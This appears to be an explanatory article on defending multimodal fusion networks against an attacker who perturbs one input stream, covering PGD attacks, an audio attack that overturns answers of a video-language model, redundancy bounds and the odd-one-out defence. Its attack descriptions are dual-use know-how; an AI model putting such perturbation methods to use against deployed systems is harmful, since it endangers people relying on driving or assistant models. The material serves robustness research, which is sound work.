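# Multimodal fusion that discounts the disagreeing input: odd-one-out networks, agreement weights, medians and voting

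## How streams are fused, and when disagreement shows which one is wrong

A multimodal neural network takes in more than one kind of input. A driving system may combine camera images with radar and LiDAR (distance measurements by laser), and a model that answers questions about a film clip may combine the frames, the soundtrack and the text of the question. Each kind of input is a modality, or stream, and the part of the network that merges the streams is the fusion layer. Engineers combine streams because they carry complementary information, which can lead to better predictions than one stream alone. They also do so because streams carry shared information. For example, a camera and a LiDAR both detect a solid object in the road, so one sensor might make up for a fault in the other.

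An attacker who controls a single stream can often make a whole multimodal network fail, even though the remaining streams still hold enough information for the right answer. Some defences change the fusion layer so that it detects the stream that disagrees with the rest and discounts or discards it. Simpler rules, such as the median, the trimmed mean and voting, limit how far any one stream can move the result without identifying which stream is wrong. All these methods assume that most streams are clean and that clean streams agree.

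### Encoders, embeddings and fusion

Write $x = (x_1, \ldots, x_k)$ for the $k$ streams of one example. In many multimodal networks each stream first passes through its own encoder $g_i$, a subnetwork that turns raw data into a vector of features. This vector, $z_i = g_i(x_i)$, is the modality embedding of stream $i$. A fusion subnetwork $h$ then turns the embeddings into one prediction:

$$f(x) = h(g_1(x_1), \ldots, g_k(x_k)).$$

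The notation comes from *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2022), which uses it for networks with three streams.

*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three stages at which networks merge streams. Early fusion joins raw inputs or low-level features before any separate processing, for example by adding radar measurements to an image as an extra colour channel. Mid-level fusion gives each stream its own encoder and merges the embeddings. Late fusion keeps the streams separate until near the output and often combines finished predictions. The formula above describes the mid-level and late designs. Early fusion produces no separate embeddings for a defence to compare.

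The two simplest ways to fuse streams are concatenation and averaging. Concatenation joins the embeddings end to end into one long vector, and later layers learn how much to take from each part. Mean fusion averages either the embeddings or the scores that each stream's own model gives to each possible answer. Yang and colleagues note that averaging the scores amounts to a soft vote among the streams.

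### The single-source attacker

A single-source attacker may perturb any one stream, within a size limit, and leaves the others clean. Yang and colleagues define the worst perturbation of stream $i$ as

$$\delta^{(i)} = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f(x_i + \delta,\, x_{-i}),\, y\big).$$

Here $y$ is the correct answer, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss (a number that grows as the prediction gets worse), $x_{-i}$ is all streams except $i$, and $\epsilon$ is the largest perturbation the test allows. For video frames, Yang and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 8/256, or eight steps on a brightness scale of 256. The definition limits how many streams the attacker may change but not which ones, so a network that withstands attacks on sound and depth but fails on images is not robust in this sense.

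No formula gives the maximum for a deep network, so researchers search for it, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD computes the direction in which a small change to the input raises the loss fastest, takes a short step that way, brings the result back within the size limit if needed, and repeats. Yang and colleagues used ten steps. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) argued that PGD solves this maximisation well enough to train networks on the perturbed inputs it produces, which is called adversarial training. PGD finds strong perturbations, but they aren't proven to be the strongest, so accuracy under PGD tends to overstate the network's robustness. Words can't be changed in small steps, so for text Yang and colleagues replaced one word per sentence.

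A defence also needs testing against an attacker who knows about it. In a white-box adaptive attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the network, including the defence, and computes the gradient through both. A detector may catch a perturbation computed against the undefended network but miss one that an adaptive attacker computed to evade it. A black-box attacker, by contrast, has no access to the network's parameters or gradients.

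Much of the damage happens before fusion. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) traces many weaknesses to the pretrained image and audio encoders that developers reuse, and to those encoders' sensitivity to small changes. *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that some streams of HighMMT, a multimodal model, were much more vulnerable than others to PGD attacks of equal strength applied to one stream at a time.

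### Why averaging does not protect

The limit $\epsilon$ applies to the input $x_i$, not to the embedding $z_i$, which can move a long way when the input moves a little. If an attack shifts one of the $k$ embeddings by $D$, averaging them only reduces the shift to $D/k$.

Suppose a network averages three streams, each of which scores the right answer 2 points above the best wrong one. To reverse the average lead by attacking one stream, an attacker has to drag that stream's lead from +2 to below −4. That is a shift of more than 6 points, three times what it would take if the network had only that stream. This would be a real defence if encoder outputs were hard to shift, but they are not. On the three benchmarks that Yang and colleagues tried, mean fusion and concatenation both broke down under an attack on a single stream. In robust statistics, the mean of $k$ inputs has a breakdown point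 of $1/k$, since one corrupted input is enough to move it arbitrarily far.

Concatenation might seem safer, because training can choose the weights. Kim and Ghosh (2019), in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, had already shown why it need not be, using a model simple enough to solve by hand. It has two streams. Stream 1 consists of a private part $p_1$ and a shared part $s$, and stream 2 consists of a private part $p_2$ and the same $s$. For a camera and a LiDAR, colour would be private to the first, depth private to the second, and the presence of an object shared. The quantity to predict is

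$$y = \beta_1 p_1 + \beta_2 p_2 + \beta_3 s.$$

A linear fusion model can read $s$ from either stream, with weight $w_1$ on the copy in stream 1 and $w_2$ on the copy in stream 2. It makes no error on clean data as long as $w_1 + w_2 = \beta_3$, so fitting clean data does not determine how the weight is split. Some splits make the model vulnerable to noise in one stream. If nearly all the weight is on stream 2, noise in that stream's copy of $s$ passes into the prediction almost undiminished, while the same noise in stream 1 has little effect.

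If $\beta_1 = \beta_2 = 1$, $\beta_3 = 10$ and all the shared weight is on stream 2, adding independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to each part of that stream causes an expected squared error of $(1^2 + 10^2)\sigma^2 = 101\sigma^2$. Splitting the shared weight evenly between the streams reduces the error to $(1^2 + 5^2)\sigma^2 = 26\sigma^2$, whichever stream is noisy. This is the best a linear model can do here without losing accuracy on clean data, because its weights are fixed and cannot shift to the clean copy of $s$ when the other copy is noisy.

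In an appendix, Kim and Ghosh replace the random noise with a bounded attack on a linear classifier. Their equations imply that, for any choice of weights, attacking only the more vulnerable of the two streams can remove at least half as much of the safety margin as attacking both.

Kim and Ghosh also tested the idea on AVOD, a real detector that finds cars in three dimensions by averaging camera and LiDAR features. On the easy cases in KITTI, a public collection of driving scenes, its average precision (the usual score for detectors, with 100 as the maximum) was 76.41 with clean data. Heavy random noise in one sensor lowered it to 47.41 in the worse of the two cases. Training with noise in one sensor at a time raised this worst case to 71.65. Ordinary robust training, which treats all streams as one input and so adds noise to both sensors at once, raised it only to 61.53. These experiments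 used random noise, however, and a network trained this way may still fail against a perturbation computed to mislead it.

### The weakness in 2026

Models have changed a great deal since 2019, but the problem remains. Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *SOUNDBREAK*, attacked large models that take audio, video and text together. They had full access to the model but altered only the audio, using the same ten-second perturbation for every clip and looping it where necessary.

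The main target was VideoLLAMA2. On AVQA, a multiple-choice test about video clips, it answered 95.6% correctly with clean sound and 3.9% under the strongest attack, which overturned 96.03% of the previously correct answers. An attack on the audio encoder alone, which did not use the question or the correct answer, still overturned 89.12%. This fits the view that a corrupted embedding is enough to change the answer and that the rest of the network does little to limit its effect.

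The strongest perturbation had a signal-to-noise ratio of −6.23 decibels, so the added sound carried about four times the energy of the original soundtrack. Many AVQA questions need both sound and picture, so a model without usable sound would get some of them wrong anyway. But it could still guess, and 3.9% is below what guessing would score. On the questions where the attack succeeded, VideoLLAMA2's average confidence was 0.85, against 0.93 with clean sound, so a low-confidence alarm would have caught few of these errors. The model's attention to the audio also roughly tripled. The attack was partly designed to do this, but the result shows that learned fusion weights can move towards the corrupted stream as well as away from it.

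It is less clear how far the result extends to other models. For Qwen 2.5 Omni and Qwen 3 Omni, Hussain and colleagues report success rates only for one of the weaker attacks. It overturned 5.10% of correct answers on Qwen 2.5 Omni and 4.40% on Qwen 3 Omni, compared with 10.27% on VideoLLAMA2. The encoder attack barely changed Qwen 3 Omni's audio embedding. Perturbations computed on one model with the weaker attack succeeded less than 5% of the time on the others. The study therefore shows near-total failure only for one model, against an attacker with full access to it, and it tested no defences.

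The camera-radar study by Zhou and colleagues covers five networks, two that detect objects and three that estimate depth, on the driving dataset nuScenes. The team distorted one sensor at a time, applying eight distortions to the camera images (various kinds of blur, and the effect of an extra lens) and three to the radar data (wrong distances, ghost points and missing points). These black-box distortions had a fixed form and were not optimised against the networks, so a PGD attacker could presumably do more damage.

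| Network and measure | Clean | Strongest Gaussian blur on camera | Clean, radar tests | 70% of radar points missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRN, detection precision (higher is better) | 0.473 | 0.353 | 0.575 | 0.559 |
| RADIANT, detection precision (higher is better) | 0.363 | 0.272 | 0.380 | 0.370 |
| Cam&mmWave, mean depth error (lower is better) | 2.037 | 10.533 | 2.037 | 2.091 |

Blurring the camera images reduced both detectors' precision by about a quarter and multiplied the depth error by five, while removing most of the radar data changed little. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the networks' depending mainly on the camera, rather than to robustness against radar attacks. Many detectors first propose objects from the image and then keep only the radar points that match a proposal. This removes bad radar data early, but no comparable step uses radar to filter out bad image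 data. Adding 10% ghost points even raised CRN's precision slightly, from 0.575 to 0.582, which suggests that the network uses little of the radar data. A network that ignores a stream is safe from attacks on it, but can't fall back on that stream when the other one fails.

### How many streams it takes to find the bad one

As a remedy, Zhou and colleagues suggest that future systems treat disagreement between camera and radar as a warning, though they add that disagreement alone does not show which of the two is wrong. The same problem is behind the old advice to sailors to take one chronometer to sea, or three, but never two, because when two clocks differ, the navigator cannot tell which has drifted.

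The general rule follows from counting. Suppose that each of $k$ streams is sufficient on its own to determine the answer, and that an attacker has corrupted $f$ of them. The $k - f$ clean streams all point to the truth. In the worst case the $f$ corrupted ones all point to the same wrong answer. The clean group is certain to be the larger only if $k - f > f$, that is, if

$$k \ge 2f + 1.$$

With two streams and one fault, disagreement shows that one stream is wrong but not which one. With three streams and one fault, the two clean streams outvote the faulty one. With four streams and two faults, the corrupted streams can agree on the same wrong answer and tie with the clean pair. If they point to different wrong answers, the clean streams are the only two that agree, but a defender cannot count on this.

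Control engineers have proved versions of this for physical systems, where the task is to work out a machine's state from sensor readings that an attacker may have falsified. Shoukry and Tabuada (2013) showed in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* that an observer can recover the state despite $s$ attacked sensors exactly when the state could still be determined after removing any $2s$ sensors. To see why the number is $2s$, suppose two different states give identical readings on all but $2s$ sensors. An attacker who controls $s$ of those sensors can make them read as the false state requires. The readings then fit both the true state with those $s$ sensors attacked and the false state with the other $s$ attacked. Recovery is therefore impossible once the attacker controls half or more of all the sensors. The survey *Sparsity in control problems* (2026) gives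 the same condition.

### Shared and complementary information

The rule $k \ge 2f + 1$ depends on the assumption that every stream can settle the question alone. Real streams seldom can. *Secure State Estimation* (2015) covers the more general case, in which it takes any $\theta$ of the streams together to determine the answer. Two different states of the world can then agree on up to $\theta - 1$ streams, so they are only certain to differ on the other $k - \theta + 1$. The defender can detect up to $k - \theta$ corruptions, and can correct $f$ of them only if

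$$f < \frac{k - \theta + 1}{2}, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad k \ge 2f + \theta.$$

With $\theta = 1$, this is the majority rule again. Each additional stream that the answer requires raises the total number of streams needed by one.

| Streams ($k$) | Streams needed for an answer ($\theta$) | Corruptions the defender can always detect | Corruptions the defender can always correct |
|---|---|---|---|
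| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The best-known experiments use three streams. When $\theta = 2$, a defender with three complementary streams can be in the same position as the navigator with two identical clocks, knowing that one is wrong but not which. Suppose three sensors measure $a$, $b$ and $a + b$, and read 2, 3 and 7. Any two readings are enough to work out both numbers, but the three are inconsistent, so one must be wrong. The true value of $a$ could be 4, $b$ could be 5, or the sum could be 5, and the readings give no reason to prefer any of these explanations. A fourth sensor that measures $a - b$ and reads −1 settles it, because only $a = 2$ and $b = 3$ agree with three of the four readings, which means the sum reading is wrong.

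In the extreme case, only one stream carries the relevant fact. Of camera, radar and LiDAR, only the camera records whether a traffic light is red or green. An attack that changes only the colour creates no disagreement, so comparing the streams cannot detect it. In Kim and Ghosh's model, this would be an attack on the private part $p_1$.

The theorems describe an idealised case, with exact readings and an attacker who can replace them with anything. The embeddings in a neural network are noisy, and clean streams disagree fairly often, as when a clip shows a quiet kitchen while a radio plays off screen. A fusion layer has to learn how much disagreement is normal, and it will sometimes flag a clean stream as wrong. However, the attacker in most experiments is restricted by the limit $\epsilon$, and a defender may have evidence besides the vote. Zhou and colleagues propose comparing each sensor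 with a forecast from the preceding moments and treating the one that departs from it as suspect, but they have not tested this. An encoder might also leave recognisable traces of an attack in its embedding. Such evidence can identify the attacked stream when the vote is tied, but the identification then depends on that evidence rather than on the disagreement.

The other assumption is that faults occur one at a time. Kim and Ghosh argue that darkness blinds a camera but not LiDAR or radar, and that a physical attack on one device need not affect the others. Yang and colleagues likewise argue that several streams usually do not fail together, particularly if the sensors are not physically coupled. In their driving experiments, however, one of the three streams is an ordinary image and another is a depth map computed from a pair of camera images, so dirt or glare on a lens could plausibly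 spoil both. An argument about accidental faults is also weaker against an attacker, who chooses which streams to corrupt. Hussain and colleagues hold that attacks on several streams at once are hard to coordinate and easy to detect, but that may not remain true.

The stream that adds most to accuracy on clean data contributes information the other streams lack, so they cannot check it. Designers therefore have to balance complementary information, which improves accuracy, against shared information, which lets streams be checked against one another. The experiments of Yang and colleagues fit this pattern. Their odd-one-out network, a small classifier that takes all the embeddings as input and identifies the perturbed stream, did better on KITTI, where an image and two depth maps describe the same scene, than on the cooking videos of EPIC-Kitchens, where pictures, motion and sound have less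 in common.

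## How the odd-one-out network and its fusion layer work

Yang and colleagues' defence adds two parts to an existing multimodal network. The odd-one-out network estimates which stream, if any, an attacker has perturbed, and a new fusion layer then gives more weight to combinations of streams that exclude it. The approach draws on research outside sensor fusion, in which one team trained networks to pick out scrambled video clips and another detected forged photographs by comparing their parts.

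### Scrambled clips and spliced photographs

In *Self-Supervised Video Representation Learning With Odd-One-Out Networks*, Fernando, Bilen and colleagues (2016) set out to teach a network about motion using unlabelled video. They cut several short clips from one video, shuffled the frames of one clip, and trained the network to pick out the shuffled clip. Researchers call such training self-supervised because the program that shuffles the frames also generates the label.

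A standard puzzle had six clips of six frames each. Each clip passed through its own branch of the network, all branches used the same weights, and a fusion layer merged them. A classifier with six outputs then gave the position of the odd clip. The team chose that position at random each time so that the network could not succeed by always giving the same answer. The network found the odd clip only 29.6% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. The purpose of the puzzle was to train filters, which the team then reused to recognise human actions in UCF101, a collection of short action videos. This reached 60.3% accuracy, compared with 50.9% for the best earlier self-supervised method they compared.

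A network can probably solve the puzzle by looking at one clip at a time, although Fernando and colleagues say this is impossible. A shuffled clip is jerky on its own, and an earlier method they cite judges single sequences as ordered or disordered. Similarly, a network can probably detect an attacked stream without comparing it to the others.

*Fighting Fake News* (Huh, Liu and colleagues, 2018) detected spliced photographs by comparing their patches with one another. A splice pastes part of one photograph into another, and the two parts usually come from different cameras or editing software. The paper trained a network on pairs of small patches from 400,000 ordinary photographs to predict whether the patches shared the same value for each of 80 items of metadata, such as the make of the lens, and whether they had gone through the same compression, blurring and resizing. A second small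 network combined these 83 predictions into one consistency score. To examine a suspect picture, the program scored many pairs of its patches and looked for a region that was inconsistent with the rest.

Although the training set contained no forgeries, the method detected the fairly simple splices in the Columbia dataset with an average precision of 0.98. Its average precision was only 0.55 on a harder dataset that included very small splices and content copied from elsewhere in the same photograph, which leaves the metadata consistent.

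A low consistency score shows that two regions do not match, but not which one was spliced in. Huh and colleagues therefore assumed that the smaller region was the splice. This is the same majority assumption, measured by area instead of the number of streams, and it fails if the forger replaces most of the picture. They also warned that a general method would have to deal with forgers who adapt to the detector.

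Yang and colleagues borrowed the idea of a puzzle with a known answer, but made the odd element a stream under attack. They added the answer that no stream is odd, which the video puzzle lacked. They also trained on attacks aimed at the detector itself, which partly addresses a forger who adapts to it.

### The classifier and its loss

The method starts with a multimodal network that already works on clean data. Its encoders $g_1, \ldots, g_k$ are then frozen, so later training does not change their weights. On KITTI, for example, each of the three encoders first learned to detect objects from its own stream alone, over about 500 passes through the training data.

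The odd-one-out network $o$ takes all the embeddings $z = (z_1, \ldots, z_k)$ and outputs $k+1$ probabilities that add up to 1. Output $o(z)_i$ is the probability that an attacker has perturbed stream $i$, and $o(z)_{k+1}$ is the probability that all streams are clean. Two fully connected layers are enough when the embeddings are plain vectors. Yang and colleagues used the encoders' final outputs as embeddings, but the network could also take features from inside the encoders. They found that comparing the predictions of single-stream models instead generally worked less well.

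Let $z_i^* = g_i(x_i + \delta^{(i)})$ be the embedding of stream $i$ after an attack. The loss for one training example is

$$\ell_{\text{odd}} = -\log o(z)_{k+1} - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \log o(z_i^*, z_{-i})_i.$$

This is the usual cross-entropy loss of a classifier, summed over $k+1$ versions of the same example. It is small if the classifier gives a high probability to "none" on the clean version and to stream $i$ on each version where stream $i$ is under attack. With three streams, a classifier that always gives each of the four answers a probability of 0.25 has a loss of $4 \ln 4 \approx 5.5$, and a perfect one has a loss of zero.

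The formula also fixes the share of training versions that contain an attack, which is three out of four when there are three streams. If an input gives no evidence either way, the classifier will therefore tend to assign a probability of about 75% to an attack of some kind. Attacks would presumably be far rarer in ordinary use, so the classifier would raise too many false alarms. A designer could correct for this by scaling up the "none" output, but that would make real attacks easier to miss.

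The loss rewards the classifier for giving the right label, whether or not it compares streams. If PGD leaves a trace in $z_1$, the classifier can learn to detect that trace and ignore $z_2$ and $z_3$. Such a detector would do well in training but might fail against an attack that leaves no such trace. Detection is better on datasets whose streams overlap more, which suggests that the classifier does compare streams, although those datasets differ in other ways too. A more direct test would be to swap in a clean soundtrack from another clip. A classifier that compares streams should flag the sound, while one that looks for traces of PGD should not. Yang and colleagues report no such test.

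### The leave-one-out experts

The new fusion layer contains $k+1$ small fusion networks, or experts. Each joins some of the embeddings end to end and passes them through a shallow neural network:

$$e_i(z) = \text{NN}_i(z_{-i}) \quad \text{for } i = 1, \ldots, k, \qquad e_{k+1}(z) = \text{NN}_{k+1}(z).$$

Expert $e_i$ reads every stream except $i$, so nothing an attacker does to stream $i$ can change its output. Only $e_{k+1}$ reads everything. The layer's output is the average of the experts, weighted by the classifier's probabilities:

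$$z_{\text{output}} = \sum_{i=1}^{k+1} o(z)_i \, e_i(z).$$

Later layers turn this vector into a prediction. If the classifier assigns probability 1 to all streams being clean, the fusion layer works like ordinary fusion by concatenation. If it assigns probability 1 to an attacker having perturbed stream 1, the fusion layer uses only $e_1$.

The formula comes from *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017), which used a mixture-of-experts layer to build very large language models. In that layer, a gating network $G$ weights the outputs of up to thousands of experts, $y = \sum_i G(x)_i E_i(x)$, and all experts take the same input. The experts have no preassigned roles, and the gate tends to settle on the same few. Those experts then receive more training and become even more likely to be chosen, so Shazeer and colleagues added extra losses to spread the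 work. In the odd-one-out design, each expert's input determines its role, and $\ell_{\text{odd}}$ gives the gate a correct answer for every training case. Each expert is the right choice in one version out of $k+1$, which should keep any of them from falling out of use.

### Training, step by step

Training changes only the classifier $o$ and the fusion subnetwork, written $\tilde h$ once it contains the new layer. The whole defended model, $f_{\text{robust}}$, consists of the frozen encoders, the classifier and the fusion subnetwork. One training update runs as follows.

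1. Set two running totals, $\ell_{\text{odd}}$ and $\ell_{\text{task}}$, to zero.
2. Draw an example $x$ with its correct answer $y$, and compute the clean embeddings $z$ with the frozen encoders.
3. Add $-\log o(z)_{k+1}$ to $\ell_{\text{odd}}$, which penalises a false alarm.
4. Compute the prediction from the clean embeddings and add its loss, $\mathcal{L}(\tilde h(z; o(z)), y)$, to $\ell_{\text{task}}$.
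5. For stream $i$, run PGD against the current $f_{\text{robust}}$ to find a perturbation $\delta^{(i)}$ (for text, replace a word instead).
6. Encode the perturbed stream to get $z_i^*$, and leave the other embeddings as they were.
7. Add $-\log o(z_i^*, z_{-i})_i$ to $\ell_{\text{odd}}$, which penalises a missed or misplaced flag.
8. Compute the prediction from the attacked set of embeddings and add its loss to $\ell_{\text{task}}$.
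9. Repeat steps 5 to 8 for each of the other streams.
10. Add the totals, $\ell = \ell_{\text{odd}} + \ell_{\text{task}}$, and change the weights of $o$ and $\tilde h$ a little in the direction that lowers $\ell$.

Step 5 matters most for the defence. The attack targets the current model, including the classifier. If the team had computed one set of perturbations in advance against the undefended network, the classifier could have learned to recognise only that set. Instead, the method uses adversarial training restricted to the fusion stage, so the attacks change as the classifier improves.

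The attack in step 5 raises the task loss $\mathcal{L}$ and has no separate term for evading the classifier. Because the gradient passes through $o(z)$, PGD still pushes $o(z)_1$ down when this would make the prediction worse. The attacks seen in training therefore evade detection only as far as this helps produce a wrong answer.

Freezing the encoders reduces the number of trained weights and helps preserve accuracy on clean data. The attacks still take a lot of compute, because PGD needs the gradient with respect to the raw input and must backpropagate through the attacked stream's encoder at each step. With three streams and ten steps each, training requires 30 of these gradient computations before each weight update. Robust training took about 20 passes through the data on KITTI and about 120 on EPIC-Kitchens. Freezing also leaves the encoders as vulnerable to attack as before, so the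 fusion layer has to handle whatever embedding the attack produces.

### Feature maps and the number of trained weights

On KITTI, an embedding is a grid of feature vectors, one for each region of the scene. The LiDAR points and stereo depths are projected onto the camera's image plane, so each grid position covers the same region in all three streams. Yang and colleagues build the classifier and the experts from 1×1 convolutions, which apply the same small network at every position, using only the features at that position. The classifier therefore produces $k+1$ probabilities per position, and the fusion layer weights its experts separately at each one. Sound and video can be aligned in time in the same way.

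Using the same small network at every position reduces the number of weights. It also lets the model discount the camera in one corner of the scene and keep it elsewhere, which could help against a sticker or a patch of glare. However, the KITTI attacks could alter all of one stream, so the training gave the classifier no examples of a stream that was bad only in places. The position-by-position comparison also depends on good calibration. If the LiDAR is slightly misaligned with the camera, clean streams will disagree at the edges of objects.

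The three benchmarks differ greatly in how much of the model needs training on attacked data. The third, CMU-MOSI, consists of filmed reviews, and the task is to judge from the video, sound and words whether the speaker's opinion is positive or negative.

| Benchmark | Frozen weights in encoders (millions) | Trained weights in fusion network (millions) | Share trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 201.1 | 6.8 | 3.3% |
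| CMU-MOSI | 253.4 | 12.3 | 4.6% |
| EPIC-Kitchens | 30.8 | 57.9 | 65.3% |

Yang and colleagues emphasise the KITTI figure, but on EPIC-Kitchens the fusion network is almost twice the size of the three encoders combined, so the method trains most of the model there. The experts must account for part of that size. Each of the $k$ leave-one-out experts takes $k-1$ embeddings and one more expert takes all $k$, which makes $k(k-1) + k = k^2$ inputs, compared with $k$ for plain concatenation. Three streams therefore give 9 inputs and six give 36.

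### What still gets through

Because the fusion layer averages its experts, it seldom excludes a stream completely. Suppose an attacker has perturbed stream 1 of three, and the classifier outputs $o = (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1)$. The classifier has identified the right stream, but the attacked embedding still contributes to the fused output.

| Expert | Streams it reads | Weight | Does the attack reach it? |
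|---|---|---|---|
| $e_1$ | 2 and 3 | 0.7 | No |
| $e_2$ | 1 and 3 | 0.1 | Yes |
| $e_3$ | 1 and 2 | 0.1 | Yes |
| $e_4$ | 1, 2 and 3 | 0.1 | Yes |

Experts that read stream 1 keep 0.3 of the weight. In general this leak is $1 - o(z)_i$ when stream $i$ is under attack.

Suppose each expert outputs a lead, meaning its score for the right answer minus its score for the best wrong one. If the clean expert $e_1$ has a lead of 2 points and the other three have an average lead of $L$, the combined lead is $0.7 \times 2 + 0.3L$, which turns negative once $L$ falls below about −4.7. Plain averaging of three streams, two of them clean with leads of 2 points each, failed when the third stream's lead fell to −4, so at this level of confidence the layer is hardly better than the mean.

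| Probability given to the attacked stream | Leak | Average lead at which the other experts overturn the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.30 | −4.7 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | −18 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | −38 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | −198 |

Protection therefore depends heavily on the classifier's confidence, which a count of correct detections does not measure. If the largest output determines the detection, (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) are equally correct, but the leak is twice as large in the second case. The layer also sets no upper limit on an expert's output. Only training limits these outputs, by penalising the experts when an attacked stream leads to a wrong prediction.

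That training has a weakness, because the gradient that reaches an expert is proportional to its weight. As the classifier gets better at flagging stream 1, experts $e_2$, $e_3$ and $e_4$ learn less from examples in which stream 1 is under attack. They may then perform poorly when the classifier misses an attack.

### A hard choice instead of an average

Using only the expert with the largest weight would stop the leak. With $o = (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1)$, the layer would output only $e_1(z)$.

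A tiny change in the classifier's output can take the hard choice from complete protection to none. Suppose stream 1 is attacked and the classifier gives streams 1 and 2 nearly equal scores. At (0.41, 0.39, 0.10, 0.10), the hard choice blocks the attack entirely, while the average leaks 0.59. At (0.39, 0.41, 0.10, 0.10), the hard choice uses only $e_2$, which reads the attacked stream, while the average leaks 0.61.

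Training is also harder, because small changes to the probabilities usually leave the winner the same. The gradient through the choice is therefore zero almost everywhere, and undefined where the winner changes. *Learning to Select, Not Relearn* (Molavi, Su and colleagues, 2026) sets out the options for a language model that picks one of several add-on modules for each token. Multiplying the winner's output by its own probability restores a gradient but shrinks the output, here to 0.7 of its size. Dividing the result by that probability corrects the size but makes the gradient zero again. The paper settles on a straight-through estimator, which uses the hard choice to compute the output and a soft one to compute the gradient. Shazeer and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping more than one expert active. In sensor fusion, *Selective Sensor Fusion for Neural Visual-Inertial Odometry* (2019)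 presents both a soft mask over camera and motion-sensor features and a random yes-or-no mask, which it trains with a smooth approximation called Gumbel-softmax.

With a hard choice, the odd-one-out classifier would be easier to train than most gates, because $\ell_{\text{odd}}$ would still train it directly on labels. However, it would lose the gradient from $\ell_{\text{task}}$, which carries information about which mistakes do the most harm.

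The more serious problem is that a hard choice would weaken the attacks used in training. PGD also relies on gradients, and a hard choice would remove the gradient it needs to change the flag. Testing with the same attacks would make the model look more robust than it is, because an informed attacker could compute the gradient through a soft copy of the classifier. Anyone who adopts a hard choice would have to do the same in training and testing.

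One compromise between soft and hard fusion is to square the probabilities and rescale them to add up to 1. This raises 0.7 to 0.94, cuts the leak from 0.3 to 0.06 and keeps a usable gradient throughout, but it also strengthens wrong flags. Training alone may also concentrate soft weights, since Molavi and colleagues found that soft mixtures of their modules often put most of the weight on one module. Yang and colleagues report no comparison between soft and hard fusion.

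### Wrong flags and encoders that mix streams

A wrong flag does more damage than a leak. If an attacker has perturbed stream 1 and the classifier flags stream 2, most of the weight goes to the expert that reads streams 1 and 3. This excludes a clean stream, so the attacked stream is now one of two instead of one of three. When Yang and colleagues put a random odd-one-out network into the EPIC-Kitchens model, accuracy at naming the action fell to 0.0% under an attack on any stream. On clean clips it was 30.1%, close to the 31.4% of the proper version. At least on this benchmark, false alarms on clean data seem to reduce accuracy only slightly, whereas a useless flag during an attack leaves the model unprotected. The classifier also has no output for two attacked streams at once.

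The construction also assumes that an attack on stream 1 changes only $z_1$. This holds if each encoder takes a single stream. If the encoders exchange information, the attack also alters $z_2$ and $z_3$. Expert $e_1$ then no longer has a clean input, so even flagging stream 1 perfectly would not keep the attack out.

Yang and colleagues chose late fusion partly because early mixing did badly in preliminary tests. On MOSI they compared two models that lacked the odd-one-out defence. One was a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) that mixes video, sound and text from the start, and the other had separate encoders. The figures are accuracies at telling positive from negative reviews, where guessing gives 50%.

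| Attacked stream | Early fusion (transformer) | Late fusion |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.9% | 56.92% |
| Video | 18.2% | 51.23% |
| Text | 27.5% | 39.1% |

Late fusion did better in each case but was still not robust. Attacks on sound or video reduced its accuracy to barely above chance, and the attack on text reduced it to below chance. With early fusion, the attacker could make the model give the wrong answer more than 70% of the time. The comparison doesn't include accuracies without an attack, and the two models differ in more than when they merge their inputs, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to early fusion.

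A similar test on UCF101 used several frames of one clip as the streams and attacked one of them. With five frames, the accuracy of early fusion fell from 70.9% to 22.5%, while the accuracy of averaging the results for separate frames fell only from 73.5% to 67.0%. With two frames, averaging fell to 46.9%. Frames from the same clip are nearly identical, which probably explains why averaging lost much less accuracy here than on EPIC-Kitchens. Yang and colleagues suggest that early fusion mixes the attacked and clean streams many times, so the attack affects the features of all of them.

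Late fusion is not reliably more robust than early fusion by itself. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) compared early and late fusion versions of the same camera and LiDAR object detector for driving. Without adversarial training, the early version was clearly more robust when the attacker could alter the whole camera image, but there was almost no difference under the other attacks. After adversarial training, the gap largely disappeared. The odd-one-out design still needs late fusion because a leave-one-out expert can exclude an attacked stream only if that stream has not already altered the embeddings of the others.

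## What the odd-one-out network gained against an attacker on one stream

Yang and colleagues tested their defence on three benchmarks with three streams each. They attacked each stream in turn, with full knowledge of the defended model. The odd-one-out network did better under attack than every other fusion method they tried, but the margin ranged from 48 percentage points on one benchmark to less than 3 on another. The benchmarks differ in how much of the gain depends on finding the attacked stream.

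### Tasks and attack sizes

EPIC-Kitchens consists of 39,596 clips that people filmed from their own point of view while working in a kitchen. The model has to name the action in each clip by choosing one of 126 verbs and one of 331 nouns. Its input streams are the video frames, the motion between frames (optical flow) and a spectrogram of the sound.

On KITTI, the model draws boxes around cars, pedestrians and cyclists. It is scored by average precision, which counts a box as correct only if it overlaps the true box enough, and cars require more overlap than pedestrians and cyclists. CMU-MOSI has 93 filmed reviews, each cut into about 23 segments. The model either classifies each segment as positive or negative or rates it on a seven-step scale.

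| Benchmark | Streams | Largest perturbation allowed |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC-Kitchens | Video frames, motion, sound | 8/256 for frames and motion, 0.8 for the spectrogram |
| KITTI | Camera image, LiDAR depth map, stereo depth map | 16/256 for each stream |
| CMU-MOSI | Video, sound, text | 8/256 for video, 0.8 for sound features, one word per sentence for text |

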